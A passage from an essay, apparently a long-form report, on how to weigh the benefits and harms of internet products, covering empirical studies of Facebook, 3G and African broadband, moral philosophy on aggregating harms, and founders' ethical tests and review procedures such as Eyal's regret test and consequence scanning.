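If an index of poor mental health rose by 0.10 SD at colleges that got Facebook and by 0.015 SD at colleges still waiting, the estimated effect would be 0.085 SD. The subtraction removes lasting differences between colleges and the effects of national events that affected all students alike. The estimate is valid only if the two sets of colleges would have changed by the same amount without Facebook.

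Braghieri and colleagues found that Facebook's arrival worsened college students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, about 22 percent of the effect of losing a job. They equate this with a rise in the share of depressed students from 25 to 27 percent. Under what they call relatively strong assumptions, Facebook's arrival would explain about 24 percent of the increase in severe depression among college students over two decades. The harm was greatest among students whose age, sex and similar traits already put them at risk of mental illness. It was also pronounced among those who lived off campus, came from poorer families or didn't belong to a fraternity or sorority. Braghieri and colleagues think the site made it easier for students to compare themselves unfavourably with their peers.

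Eckles (2023), in *thefacebook and mental health trends*, doubts the assumption that, without Facebook, mental health would have followed the same trend at all the colleges Braghieri and colleagues compare. Facebook chose the order of its expansion strategically, starting with elite universities, and the colleges fall into only four groups by semester of arrival. Students in the first group already had worse mental health than those in the last, by about as much as the effect that Braghieri and colleagues estimate. The result therefore depends on comparing students at universities such as Harvard and Duke with students at community colleges. Without the first group, the estimate falls to 0.059 SD, with a plausible range from about −0.02 to 0.14, and is no longer statistically significant. It also loses significance without the last group.

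Braghieri and colleagues replied that leaving out the first group could make the estimate too low, because its students had the longest exposure and perhaps the highest risk. They also ran a second analysis that avoids comparing unlike colleges. It compares students at the same college who had had access to Facebook for different lengths of time. Eckles, who has worked for Facebook and Twitter, didn't examine that analysis and called the study's general approach promising. Some harm seems more likely than none, but its size is uncertain.

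The Facebook in the study also differed greatly from today's. In 2004 it had profiles and lists of friends but no feed of posts. The survey recorded students' distress but not the friendships they kept up after graduation. Braghieri and colleagues say their results don't imply that social media is harmful overall, because nobody has measured its other effects in the same way.

### Mobile internet and trust in government

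The internet also affects politics. In *3G Internet and Confidence in Government*, Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya (2020) studied the spread of 3G, the first mobile networks fast enough for people to browse the web and watch videos on their phones. They linked coverage maps to a survey of 840,537 people in 2,232 regions of 116 countries between 2008 and 2017 to see whether opinion in each region shifted as coverage grew.

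Governments and phone companies don't choose at random which regions get 3G first, so Guriev and colleagues checked their results using lightning strikes. Frequent strikes make networks more expensive to build and maintain, so stormy regions got 3G more slowly for reasons that have little to do with politics. This method gave the same result. The researchers also found no fall in approval of the government with the older 2G networks, which carried texts but hardly any web pages. Confidence in the local police didn't fall either, as one would expect if people judge the police from what they see on the street.

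Over the decade, 3G reached another 39 percent of people in the average region. As a result, the share of people with confidence in the national government fell by 2.5 percentage points, from an average of 51 percent, and the share who thought corruption was widespread rose by 1.4 points, from 77 percent. Approval fell only where the state didn't censor the internet, and it fell more where the state controlled newspapers and television. In the least corrupt countries, such as Denmark and Switzerland, approval rose. After real scandals, including the Panama Papers leak of offshore accounts, perceptions of corruption increased more in regions with 3G, so people seem to have been learning something true about their governments.

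Guriev and colleagues examined 102 parliamentary elections in 33 European democracies and estimated that a decade's growth in internet coverage reduced the governing party's vote share by 4.7 percentage points. Turnout fell by 2 points. Right-wing populists gained 4.6 points and left-wing populists 3.6, while other opposition parties gained nothing. If voters had only learned that their governments were corrupt, the moderate opposition should have gained too, so learning about corruption can't be the whole explanation.

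The main gap in the study is that Guriev and colleagues couldn't separate the effects of exposure from those of falsehood. Their example of exposure is a 2017 YouTube video that accused Dmitry Medvedev, then Russia's prime minister, of corruption. Their example of falsehood is the false stories that Jair Bolsonaro's supporters spread on WhatsApp during Brazil's 2018 election. A loss of confidence caused by the video is a benefit of the internet and one caused by the false stories is a harm, but the 2.5 points include both.

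### Fast internet and jobs in Africa

The best-known estimate of the internet's economic benefits in poor countries comes from Hjort and Poulsen's *The Arrival of Fast Internet and Employment in Africa* (2019). Between 2009 and 2012, ten undersea cables reached the African coast. Hjort and Poulsen compared places close to the national fibre lines with places a little further away, before and after the cables connected each country. In data from 12 countries, they found large gains in employment, mostly in skilled jobs, with little sign that the jobs had moved from elsewhere. Less educated workers gained too, and average incomes rose.

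*A (partial) Replication Study of Hjort and Poulsen (2019)* (Sangnier, 2023) reproduced most of the results from the published materials, but reproducing a calculation doesn't test the choices behind it. In *The Arrival of Fast Internet and Employment in Africa*, Roodman (2024) found one choice that mattered a great deal. Hjort and Poulsen had counted a place as connected if it lay within about 560 metres of a fibre line, and compared it with places up to 11 kilometres away. But most Africans with broadband get it wirelessly, often far from any line, and most of the surveys didn't record locations to within 560 metres. In one of the three surveys, 3G coverage was lower in the supposedly connected places. Roodman moved the boundary out to 5 or 11 kilometres, in one version measuring from the network's junctions instead of its lines, which matched the real coverage much better.

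| Version of the analysis | Average gain in employment (percentage points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Hjort and Poulsen's original results | 3.6 | 1.2 |
| After Roodman's corrections to data and locations | 2.6 | 0.7 |
| With Roodman's wider zones | 0.4–0.5 | 0.7 |

The true figure probably lies within two standard errors of the estimate, so for the last row it could plausibly be anything from a loss of about 1 point to a gain of nearly 2. Roodman, who worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, also traced an apparent increase in night-time lighting mainly to a change of satellite in 2010. Hjort and Poulsen had taken the increase as a sign of economic growth.

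The cables may still have created jobs. Roodman's method and the original both compare nearby places, so they can't detect a benefit that those places share, such as a bank or port that works better for the entire country. Someone adding up the internet's benefits in 2019 could have included a 3.6-point gain in employment with some confidence, but would now have to allow that the gain might be zero.

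### Australia's ban for under-16s

Facebook's early expansion and the spread of 3G gave people new access to the internet, whereas Australia has tried to take social media away from children. Since December 10, 2025, technology companies that fail to keep under-16s from having accounts have risked fines of up to A$54.6 million. Nowak (2026), in *What can we learn from Australia’s social media ban for teens?*, reports that before the ban teenagers shared tips for getting round it, such as making a double chin to fool the age checks, and that only one in four planned to stop using social media. Jeff Hancock, whose Stanford laboratory is helping the Australian government evaluate the ban, says teenagers felt they were losing things such as contact with sports teams and grandparents and, for some, a small business.

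If only a quarter of teenagers stop, the effect will be hard to detect. Suppose that quitting improves a teenager's mood by 0.06 SD, as leaving Facebook did for adults. The average improvement across all teenagers would then be only 0.015 SD. Detecting a difference a quarter of the size takes sixteen times as many people, about 139,000 instead of 8,700. The ban was supposed to free everyone from the collective trap at once, but the trap remains if most classmates keep their accounts. A disappointing result would therefore be poor evidence about what happens when a whole age group is offline.

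The law also gives researchers no random comparison group. They can compare 15-year-olds with 16-year-olds, who are friends with one another, or with teenagers in other countries, whose lives differ in other ways. Losing social media can also affect a child differently from never having had it. A 15-year-old who loses her accounts has already organised her social life around them, while a child who was ten when the ban began may never do so. The younger child's experience is the better guide to a childhood without social media, but researchers will need years to observe it.

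### Is there a common unit?

Even if all these estimates were exact, nobody could add them up as they stand. They include 2 extra cases of depression per 100 students, a 2.5-point drop in confidence in government, perhaps half a point more employment in parts of Africa, and many other effects.

The usual way to compare different benefits and harms is to convert them all into money, as with consumer surplus, or into wellbeing. The British Treasury's guidance on wellbeing uses as its unit one point of life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, for one person for one year. Jobs, friendships and illness all affect how satisfied people are, so in principle their effects can all be measured in this unit.

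Some philosophers think the conversion hides the fact that some values are *incommensurable*, meaning that no common scale measures them both. Joseph Raz offered a test for this in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Someone might be unable to say whether a world with the internet and its jobs is better or worse than a world with closer neighbourhoods. If the two were exactly equal, adding a thousand jobs to the first would make it better than the second. But she would probably still be unable to choose, in which case the two weren't equal, and neither was better.

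Utilitarians have a good reply, which is that she may simply be unsure. Someone judging two sacks of grain by eye may also be unable to tell which is heavier, even after a handful is added to one, yet each sack has a weight. They add that people make such trades constantly. A graduate who moves to a distant city for work gives up time with friends, and a government that funds broadband instead of clinics has compared the two, even if it never says how much of one it would give up for the other.

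The reply shows that people must choose, but not that their choices measure anything. It is also weakest for effects that matter apart from how they make people feel. Learning the truth about a corrupt minister may not make the public more satisfied with life, and Guriev and colleagues found that the fall in confidence didn't come from any change in general life satisfaction. Most people would still count the knowledge as a gain.

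### Many small gains and a few grave harms

Measuring benefits and harms in a common unit creates its own difficulty when the harms include deaths. Suppose that a 16-year-old who takes her own life would otherwise have lived another 65 years at 7 points of life satisfaction a year, and that being dead counts as zero. Her death is then a loss of 455 points. If an app makes each user a hundredth of a point happier for a year, the gains to 45,500 users offset that loss. With 100 million users, the app could be linked to more than 2,000 such deaths a year and still have a net benefit.

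Many people find that conclusion appalling, and John Rawls gave a reason in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). It makes sense to accept an hour at the dentist for years without toothache, because the same person suffers and benefits. Utilitarians apply this reasoning to a whole society as if it were a single person. But the girl who died gets nothing from the other users' pleasure. Philosophers call this the objection from the *separateness of persons*.

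T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) describes a case relevant to technology companies. Jones, who works at a television station, is trapped under equipment that is giving him painful electric shocks. His colleagues can free him only by stopping the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon holds that they must stop it however many people are watching, because each viewer would lose very little and Jones is in agony.

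Utilitarians have several answers. Alastair Norcross, in *Comparing Harms* (1997), points out that a much lower speed limit would save lives, but hardly anyone thinks it is wrong for a government to allow faster driving. The benefit of faster driving is mostly convenience spread over millions of people, so most of us already accept that enough small gains can outweigh deaths. Norcross is making a more careful version of Mosseri's argument about cars.

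Their second answer is a chain of comparisons. Saving one person from terrible pain seems worse than saving a thousand people from very slightly milder pain. Saving each of those thousand seems worse than saving another thousand people from pain that is slightly milder again. Enough of these steps lead to a mild headache, so if "better than" is transitive, preventing some number of mild headaches is better than preventing the terrible pain. Critics have to reject one of the steps or deny that "better than" is transitive, and both are hard to accept.

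Utilitarians can also adjust their view by giving extra weight to gains and losses for the worst off, which can turn a positive total negative, as with the invented app. No finite weight would satisfy Scanlon, however, because the combined benefit to a large enough audience would still outweigh the harm to Jones.

The comparison with driving is weaker than it looks, because nearly all drivers both gain from the speed and run the risk, so each could reasonably accept the arrangement in advance. An adult who opens an account might accept a tiny risk of serious distress on the same terms. A thirteen-year-old can't, and neither can someone attacked by a mob because of a rumour on a network she has never joined. A company that knows which users are in trouble is also in a similar position to Jones's colleagues, who know who he is and can rescue him.

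The objection from the separateness of persons doesn't automatically count against building a network. An isolated teenager may find the only people who persuade him to stay alive there, and he would lose as much if it were never built as somebody else would lose if it were. When there are grave losses on both sides, many critics of adding up benefits and harms would again allow the number of people affected to matter. The objection is decisive only where a few people suffer greatly for gains that are trivial to everyone else.

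### Different values, different totals

People who agree on the size of the internet's effects may still disagree about which are benefits and which are harms. Brey (2006), in *Evaluating the Social and Cultural Implications of the Internet*, contrasts two views. Esther Dyson, an early enthusiast, thought the internet gave people a chance to take charge of their own lives. In 2000 the Council of Torah Sages, a group of leading Orthodox rabbis in Israel, banned it from Jewish homes as "1,000 times more dangerous than television". The rabbis recognised that it had benefits, but saw no way to balance them against the moral harm. Brey traces the disagreement to different systems of value, with Dyson's based on individual freedom and free markets and the rabbis' on obedience to God's law.

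Brey lists ten benefits and twelve harms that people commonly attribute to the internet, and several of them are opposites. People say, for example, that it helps them form communities but draws them away from the ones they had, and that it helps them learn but shortens their attention spans. Many of the harms are comparative. Critics grant that people talk or shop online but complain that they do it less well than before.

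To sort out such disputes, Brey proposes separating the factual claims in each view from the value judgments. His example is the philosopher Albert Borgmann's view that cyberspace is an escape into a trivial and glamorous substitute for reality. This view combines factual claims about why people go online and what they find there with a judgment that authenticity and context matter greatly. Evidence can test the factual claims but not the judgment. Brey thinks both factual claims are too sweeping, since many people go online to deal with people they already know.

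Even with good data, people can disagree about what counts as a benefit. Two readers may accept the finding of Guriev and colleagues that 3G reduced confidence in government by 2.5 points and helped populist parties. If one thinks most governments deserve less confidence than they get and the other fears for stable institutions, the first will count both effects as benefits and the second will count both as harms. Better measurement of these effects would not settle their disagreement, though evidence on how much of the change came from false stories might. *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care* (Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski, 2026) reports that even the professional scientific bodies that have examined social media and adolescent mental health reached different conclusions and recommended different policies.

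Brey concludes that any overall assessment is relative to a set of values, but can still be useful to a group that shares those values or a society that has negotiated them democratically. He probably makes the assessments sound more subjective than they are. As he says, nearly everyone agrees that easy access to useful information is good and that hateful information is harmful, and hardly anybody is indifferent to teenage depression. People's values differ much more on trust, community and religion than on illness. If a founder publishes separate figures for each effect, instead of a single number based on the founder's own values, readers with different values can reach their own totals.

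### Whether a net verdict is any use

Bak-Coleman and colleagues would stop trying to calculate a total. They think we can't answer whether the world would be better off without social media, because nobody can observe that world, and that the answer would be useless because no one could act on it. Billions of people depend on the platforms, and removing access is conceivable only for particular groups, such as children in Australia. They illustrate the first point with cars, the same example Mosseri used to defend the platforms. They say nobody will ever know what America would be like if it had not built its transport around the car.

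They recommend comparing specific designs instead, for example by testing whether ranking posts by engagement leads to unhealthy overuse. Companies can test such changes for longer than they can keep people off a platform, and can adopt whichever version works. Comparing designs also makes benefits and harms easier to add up, because if two versions of an app provide the same friendships, news and jobs, only the effects that differ need weighing.

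Small comparisons are complicated too, as the review's example of community notes shows. These are fact-checks that users write and the platform attaches to misleading posts. In experiments, people shared posts with notes much less. But a model fitted to data from the 2020 American election predicted that notes would barely change what people saw, because influential accounts spread their posts widely before any note appeared. Later observations were consistent with this prediction. Bak-Coleman and colleagues want to study the effects of designs at scale through experiments that assign designs to whole communities instead of individuals, combined with models and long-term observation.

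The argument against net verdicts is convincing for a regulator facing a platform that half the country already uses, but it doesn't carry over to someone who hasn't launched yet. Suppose a founder can build an app in two ways, one with a net effect of minus 4 million units and the other with a net effect of minus 1 million. The second design is better, but launching it would still do net harm. The founder can see this only by comparing it with not launching, which is still an easy option at that stage. An investor deciding whether to fund the app, or an engineer deciding whether to join, faces the same choice about whether to go ahead at all.

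The founder's question is also narrower than the one the review rejects. It is about how one product compares with what rivals would do without it, so answering it doesn't require judging the internet as a whole. Evidence about earlier products helps. For example, a founder who plans to show every student's profile to every other student can learn from what Braghieri and colleagues found at American colleges, allowing for the differences.

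A founder who expands in stages can also produce better evidence than Facebook's expansion did by admitting towns or universities in random order. The places still waiting would then be comparable to those already connected, and any difference between them would include the effects friends have on one another. The company would give up some freedom to choose where to launch first, and it would have to measure more than sign-ups.

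## The tests founders use to judge a product

To compare towns with and without an app, a founder needs a working product, thousands of users and several months. Founders make most product decisions sooner than that, and they have quicker tests, some of which one person can finish in a few minutes.

To see how these tests work, imagine a video app that automatically plays one clip after another without end. Suppose its effects match those of the invented photo app. A million users gain 10 units of wellbeing each in the first year and 5 in the second. Every year, another 50,000 lose 100 units each, mostly through lost sleep, and bystanders lose 3 million units in total.

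### Would I use it, and does it help?

Nir Eyal founded two technology companies and then wrote *Hooked* (2014), a guide to building products that people use out of habit. In *The Morality of Manipulation*, an essay on his blog Nir and Far, he proposes a test called the *manipulation matrix*. Before anyone writes code, makers ask whether they will use the product themselves and whether it will help users materially improve their lives.

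| | Maker believes it improves users' lives | Maker doesn't believe it does |
|---|---|---|
| Maker would use it | Facilitator | Entertainer |
| Maker wouldn't use it | Peddler | Dealer |

Eyal objects morally only to the dealer, whom he accuses of exploitation and compares to a casino or a drug dealer. He thinks peddlers mean well but usually fail, because they don't understand users whose needs they don't share. Entertainers make something worthwhile, though people soon tire of it. He thinks facilitators who believe in their product and use it have met their moral obligation, and that if a few users go to extremes, those users are responsible.

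The founder of the video app watches it every evening and has learned to cook from it, so she answers yes to both questions and counts as a facilitator. If she admits that it mostly amuses people, she becomes an entertainer and can still go ahead. The matrix would stop only a founder who neither likes the app nor believes in it, and that founder presumably already knew there was a problem. The matrix may be more useful to employees and investors, whom Eyal also has in mind, since they can join a project without having asked what it is for.

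Eyal expects makers who use their own products to notice any ill effects. In a 2018 interview quoted by the designer Per Axbom, he told them to break the drug dealer's rule against getting high on one's own supply. But fewer than 5 percent of the video app's users are badly hurt, so even if founders were typical users, a team of five would have a 78 percent chance of including no one who is badly hurt. And founders are not typical, since they are usually adults with absorbing work who know how to turn off notifications.

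Axbom adds that the matrix leaves out people who never use the product, and gives rental electric scooters as an example. The founders surely ride the scooters and believe they improve people's lives, so they count as facilitators under the matrix. But blind people and wheelchair users find scooters lying across pavements they had used safely for years. They are too few to hurt the company by boycotting it, and they weren't customers to begin with.

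The first question also gives odd answers for products that makers have no reason to use. An engineer without diabetes who designs an insulin pump counts as a peddler, because Eyal's only exception is for something the maker would have used when younger. The answer to the second question depends on the maker's values. In the 2019 interview *Indistractable with Nir Eyal*, on UX Podcast, Eyal said he had chosen a Bible app as a case study in *Hooked* partly to show this. Whether people approve of an app that makes reading scripture a habit will depend on whether they think religion brings people together or divides them.

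Eyal tells makers that only they can decide what counts as a material improvement. That leaves the judgment to the person who gains most from deciding that the product is one. The founder of the video app may have put her savings into it and hired her friends. Even if she is honest, she could remember the cooking lessons people watched more clearly than the late nights they spent on the app.

### The regret test

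Eyal later wanted a test that a whole organisation could use. In Big Think's *Use the Regret Test to Promote Ethical Behavioral Design*, he explains why he rejected three other standards. Google's old motto, "Don't be evil", was too subjective. Lawyers suggested disclosure, but nobody reads terms of service. The golden rule assumes that designers know what users would want.

His replacement is the *regret test*. In *Ask a Behavioral Scientist*, Eyal says a company should ask whether people would still do what the design leads them to do if they knew everything the designer knows. If they would regret it, the company shouldn't use the technique. Researchers recruit a representative sample of users, walk them through the product, tell them what the company knows, and ask them. Technology companies already test new features on users, so this adds only one more question. Eyal also suggests repeating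 the test after launch. He deleted Facebook from his phone because he regretted the time he spent scrolling, and he thinks Facebook ought to want to hear from people like him.

For the video app, researchers might tell people that a visit meant to last five minutes typically lasts forty, and that the heaviest users sleep less, then ask whether they would still open the app tonight. This clearly improves on the matrix, because someone other than the founder answers and she may not like the result.

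The result depends on which action the researchers ask about. Hardly anyone regrets watching one more clip, but someone who has watched ninety and has to get up in five hours may regret the evening, and someone looking back on a year may regret the habit. A company that asks only about the next clip will pass the test nearly every time.

The test also depends on what the designer knows. A founder who has never studied sleep has nothing to tell the sample about it, so the less research she does, the easier it is to pass. If General Motors had told drivers everything it knew about leaded petrol in 1922, they would have learned that it had run no experiments on the danger, but a careless company could easily leave that out. Even a careful company won't know before launch what two years of use does to people.

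Eyal doesn't say how many regretful users are too many. About 95 percent of the video app's users gain from it, even in the second year, when its net effect is minus 3 million units. A founder who needs only a majority without regrets would therefore pass it in both years. A team that interviews only 20 users has a 38 percent chance of missing everyone who is badly hurt.

A product can also pass this test because its users are in a collective trap. A student who stays on an app only because her classmates are there knows what it does to her, but she would join again because staying off alone is worse. Researchers could detect this by asking whether she would prefer that nobody at her college had the app. They could also include some of the bystanders by asking people who don't use the app.

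Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, gave a more exact version of the test for Sora, an app with a feed of short AI-generated videos. According to The Decoder, Altman said that after six months most users should judge that the app had left them better off than if they had never used it. Otherwise OpenAI would make significant changes, and if those failed, it would close the app. This test has a period, a threshold, a baseline and a consequence, which is more than most founders commit to in public. But a majority threshold would allow nearly half the users to be worse off. The test also relies on users to guess how those six months would have gone without the app, which researchers need a comparison group to estimate.

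On March 24, 2026, just under six months after the app's launch, OpenAI announced that it would close Sora. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported that the company wanted to narrow its focus and that the app was using a lot of scarce computing power. Altman soon added that the app would have needed addictive features to become commercially viable, and that he didn't want to build them (Çelebi, 2026). This fits OpenAI's *The Sora feed philosophy* (2026), which promised to rank videos to encourage creativity over passive scrolling and to let parents control continuous scrolling for teenagers. Both reasons may be true, but neither is that most users looked back and felt no better off, so the closure can't show whether the test works. It does suggest that a founder may give up a product on principle, though this is easier when the product is expensive to run than when it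 is profitable.

### Would I want my own children to use it?

Another common test is whether founders would want their own children to use the product. It leads them to think about someone they would not harm for revenue instead of a million strangers, and other people can check their answer against what they do at home.

Neal Mohan, the chief executive of YouTube, has said publicly that he and his wife limit the time their three children spend on YouTube and other media, and are stricter on weekdays than at weekends, according to NDTV. Bhaimiya, in *YouTube's CEO limits his kids' social media use*, describes him as the latest of several technology executives to say something similar. Eyal was stricter on the podcast, where he saw nothing wrong with up to two hours a day of suitable screen time but thought children should preferably wait until after high school to use social media.

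Critics often, and a little unfairly, call founders hypocrites for limiting their own children's use of a product. A baker can limit her children's cakes without being ashamed of her trade. But the limit does show that the parent thinks children would choose too much on their own. A founder who thinks this should ask whether the product sets the same limit for other people's children, whose parents may not know it is needed.

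Some founders ask whether they would let their own children use the product. The founder of a video app might sincerely say yes because her son would use it for half an hour a day and leave his phone charging in the kitchen overnight, but that tells her little about a child whose parents work nights. She might also say yes only because his whole class is on the app and he would otherwise be left out, though she would be happier if none of them had it. The test also leaves out non-users, such as the pedestrians affected by scooters, since a scooter founder would be glad to let a teenager ride to school. Nor does it help with products for adults, because a winemaker wouldn't want her children to drink the wine, and that is no objection to making it.

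### Should anyone teach habit formation?

Some critics think these tests come too late, because the problem is the techniques Eyal teaches. *Hooked* describes a loop of four steps, which MIT Technology Review's *Compulsive Behavior Sells* (2015) explains using one of his workshops. A *trigger*, such as an email saying that a friend has tagged you in a photo, leads to an *action*, logging in. You get a *reward*, the photo and its comments, and then make an *investment*, perhaps a comment of your own, which brings a reply and so another trigger. Rewards work best when they vary, as the psychologist B. F. Skinner found when training animals. Eyal compares scrolling through a feed to pulling the lever of a slot machine.

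The endless feed fits this loop because some clips are dull, some are wonderful, and the next is always a second away. Companies have also applied the loop to drier products. Eyal helped the travel site Expedia, which had a "senior product manager of compulsion". Expedia found that visitors who used its saved-search feature were twice as likely to return within a day as those who didn't, though only a small percentage of visitors used it.

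Eyal opened the workshop by saying that he wasn't an advocate of addiction, which by definition hurts the user. On the podcast, he explained that a habit is only an impulse to do something with little thought. About 40 percent of what people do each day is habitual, and most of it helps them. He gives the example of an app that tells people which exercise to do next at the gym. He argues that people who install it have consented because they want the habit, and that products that don't help people will lose their customers anyway. He thinks the worse problem is that most software isn't good enough to become a habit, and he wanted to share the techniques that social media and gaming companies already had with everyone.

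Axbom, who co-hosts the podcast, accepts that people can consent to a gym app that reminds them to exercise. But he objects that someone who joins a network to keep up with friends hasn't agreed to a design that keeps her there to see advertisements. He also rejects fighting bad habits with good ones. He argues that if companies compete to shape what people do without thinking, the company with the most money wins, and he would rather teach people to notice the techniques.

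In 2019 Eyal published *Indistractable*, a book about resisting distraction, which NZ Herald (2019) described as a "how-to-undo" to go with the earlier how-to. According to Chandler (2020), James Williams complained in a *Guardian* review that the book treats distraction as a weakness of character and excuses designers and companies.

Eyal is right that the techniques can't be the whole problem, since nobody would forbid a reminder to check one's blood sugar. But his definition of addiction doesn't help a founder, because the same feed can give one user a pleasant habit and leave another sleepless, and the founder can't tell how many there are of each without studying them. The claim that harmful products lose their customers is also doubtful, since a third of the TikTok users in the campus experiment said they would prefer a world without the app they were using.

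The podcast hosts argued to Eyal that most people lack the skills to resist these designs and that the industry should protect them. He called this paternalistic and compared it to supporting Prohibition in the belief that other people couldn't handle alcohol. This is a good argument against a ban but a weak one against changing a default. If a video feed paused after twenty minutes, people who wanted to keep watching could do so with one tap.

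Eyal also thinks societies adapt to new technology, as they did when smoking in other people's living rooms became unacceptable. He compares technology's dangers to shipwrecks, which became rare because people built better ships. Axbom's co-host, James Royal-Lawson, pointed out after the interview that governments have regulated shipping for longer than almost any other industry, and that in most countries an unseaworthy ship can't legally leave port. Eyal said that people should identify harm to third parties precisely and restrict it, as a carbon tax does with pollution. Governments could act on that advice, but a founder has to decide whether to build something before any such tax exists.

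### Procedures that look beyond the user

Several organisations have designed procedures that bring in more people than the founder and look for harm to more people than the users.

Vallor recommends *ethical risk sweeping*, or repeated checks for ethical risks, in *Ethical Toolkit*, published by Santa Clara University's Markkula Center for Applied Ethics. She models it on the tests in which security specialists try to break into a company's systems. Companies keep repeating those tests even when they find nothing. In her example, a fictional maker of health gadgets trains new employees for half a day. Project managers then run a sweep at four stages: the first proposal, the prototype, the trial with early users, and the checks after release. At each stage every team member must present some risks, and useful contributions count in performance reviews. At one or more stages, the manager must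 also consult outsiders, such as early users or critics who agree to keep the details confidential.

The team records every risk, even a trivial one, and classifies it. A "no-go" risk ends the project. The company has to monitor and reduce any other significant risk.

At the proposal stage of the video app, an engineer might point out that people will post clips mocking strangers. At the prototype stage, a designer might notice that nothing in the feed gives users a reason to stop at midnight. A teacher who tries the early version might report that pupils without the app can't join in at lunch. The first and third risks fall on people who don't use the app, and the founder wouldn't have found either by asking herself whether she liked it. But a sweep only lists harms, without comparing them with the benefits, and Vallor leaves the company to decide which risks are no-go.

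She adds a *pre-mortem*, in which a team imagines that the project has turned into an ethical disaster and works out how it happened. In another exercise, the team lists everyone the product would affect and asks how it knows what those people want. In her example, the designers of an app to help young autistic people in social settings realise they have never asked any autistic people whether they want one.

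Doteveryone, a British think tank that campaigned for responsible technology until it closed in 2020, designed *consequence scanning* as a lighter test that fits into a software team's ordinary meetings. Product managers, engineers and people who know the users meet when they first plan a product, when they set its future direction, and when they design a new feature. They write down the intended and unintended consequences they can think of, choose which good ones to pursue and which bad ones to reduce, and sort them by how much control they have over each. The video app's team can act directly on the missing stopping point, try to influence phone makers over night-time settings, and only monitor how schools respond. The team can put the resulting tasks straight into its schedule. The results depend heavily on who takes part, since a team of people in their twenties may not think of a nine-year-old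 with a borrowed phone.

The *Ethical OS*, which the Institute for the Future and the Omidyar Network published in 2018, makes up for some of this by supplying ideas. Founders, product teams or investors can use it at any stage to discuss fourteen short scenarios about the coming years and then check a product against eight "risk zones", including disinformation, addiction, surveillance and criminal use. For the video app, the questions about addiction would quickly show that the company earns more when people stay longer. The process helps users identify the zones that matter most for their product and gives them strategies to consider, such as paying outsiders to find ethical flaws, as companies already do for security flaws. Like any checklist, it works best for known kinds of harm.

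These three procedures produce lists and tasks but no total, which *impact-weighted accounts* are meant to provide. A project at Harvard Business School, led by the accounting scholar George Serafeim, developed ways to price a company's effects on its customers, employees and the environment, and to set these beside its profit. Accountants would do this once a year, mainly for investors. In *How to Measure a Company's Real Impact* (2020), Serafeim and the investor Ronald Cohen reported results for 1,694 companies that had made money in 2018. Subtracting the cost of environmental damage would have wiped out the earnings of 252 of them, or 15 percent, and cut those of 543 by at least a quarter.

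Suppose the video app makes a profit of $20 million in its first year. An accountant values the million contented users' enjoyment at $50 each and the other 50,000 users' lost sleep at $1,200 each, and leaves out the bystanders:

20 + 50 − 60 = +$10 million

At $1,500 for the lost sleep, the total would be minus $5 million. If the accountant also measured enjoyment by what people would need to be paid to quit alone, that figure would include the compensation trapped users want for being left out. Economists have published estimates of the damage from a ton of carbon dioxide, but there is no agreed price for a teenager's sleep. The total is only as reliable as these prices, so a company should publish them with it. Annual accounts also come out after the harm has happened, so they are more useful for comparing established companies than for deciding whether to launch a product.

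### Do such aids change decisions?

There is little evidence on whether these tests change what makers do. The most direct study, *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018), tested a simpler aid, a written code of ethics. In it, 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States read 11 short scenarios in which they had just joined a company as lead developer. The scenarios came from questions on a programmers' forum, an older study of business ethics and the news. In each, participants chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

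The researchers told about half the participants, chosen at random, that the ACM Code was central to the company's culture, and had them read a short version of it with a link to the full text. They told the others only that the company had strong ethical standards. The two groups' answers did not differ significantly in any scenario, among students or professionals. Leaving out two students who had hardly looked at the Code did not change this result.

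One scenario resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software recognised an official emissions test and reduced the car's pollution until the test was over. Willingness to write such software was fairly common, whether or not people had read the Code:

| Would build the test-evading software | With the ACM Code | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 5 of 29 (17%) | 7 of 34 (21%) |
| Professionals | 21 of 49 (43%) | 21 of 56 (38%) |

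The experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect. Among the professionals, the Code could plausibly have reduced willingness to build the software by 13 percentage points or raised it by 24. Both groups also heard that the company cared about ethics, so the experiment measured only what the Code adds to that message. It also measured what people said they would do rather than what they did. McNamara and colleagues had first tried interviews, but people were uncomfortable discussing ethical decisions they had made at work. Still, the result makes it hard to believe that giving developers a code will do much by itself. Research on codes in other kinds of work is mixed, with several studies finding fewer unethical choices and others finding no effect.

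Prior knowledge seemed to matter more. None of the nineteen students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal would have built the software, a difference from the other students that would rarely arise by chance. The researchers didn't choose who knew about the scandal, and students who follow the news may be more cautious anyway. Still, the result gives some support to another of Vallor's tools, the study of past cases. An experiment could easily test the effect by telling half the participants about the scandal.

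Newer experiments have mostly measured whether tools help people think of harms. In 2024 Rock Yuren Pang and colleagues tested BLIP, a system that collects real examples of technology's undesirable effects from online articles, on 15 computer science researchers. The researchers listed more harms, and more kinds of harm, with BLIP than from memory or by searching the web. In the same year Zijie Wang and colleagues tested Farsight, which shows people building AI applications news of related incidents as they work. The 42 participants in their study were better at spotting possible harms unaided afterwards. These results are encouraging for a risk sweep, which depends on what harms people can think of, but they don't show that anyone went on to build something different.

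A Stanford University program, described by Michael Bernstein and colleagues in 2021, withheld certain grants for artificial intelligence research until the researchers had written down the risks to society and satisfied a panel of colleagues. The panel reviewed 41 proposals in the first year, and 58 percent of the researchers who answered a survey said the process had influenced the design of their project. These are self-reports with no comparison group, but the effect is much larger than any found for a code of ethics.

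### Who decides, and what they are paid for

The engineers at Volkswagen could see the problem without a code of ethics. Some objected to their managers but didn't go to the authorities, according to McNamara and colleagues. Similarly, in Vallor's invented case of a failed video game, the company's review finds that people had foreseen every ethical problem during development. Poor communication between teams kept anyone from acting, and team leaders had been rewarding "cohesion", which discouraged people from raising worries.

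The best-documented real case is Instagram's decision about filters that mimic plastic surgery. In 2019 Instagram banned these filters and was discussing whether to lift the ban. The policy, communications and well-being teams wanted to keep the ban while they gathered more data on harm to teenage girls, according to emails shown in court and reported by The Jerusalem Post. That November Margaret Gould, a vice-president for product design, urged other executives to disallow the filters, citing mental health experts' concerns, according to court documents described by Silicon Republic. Fortune (2026) reports that Meta consulted 18 experts, who advised that the filters could harm teenage girls.

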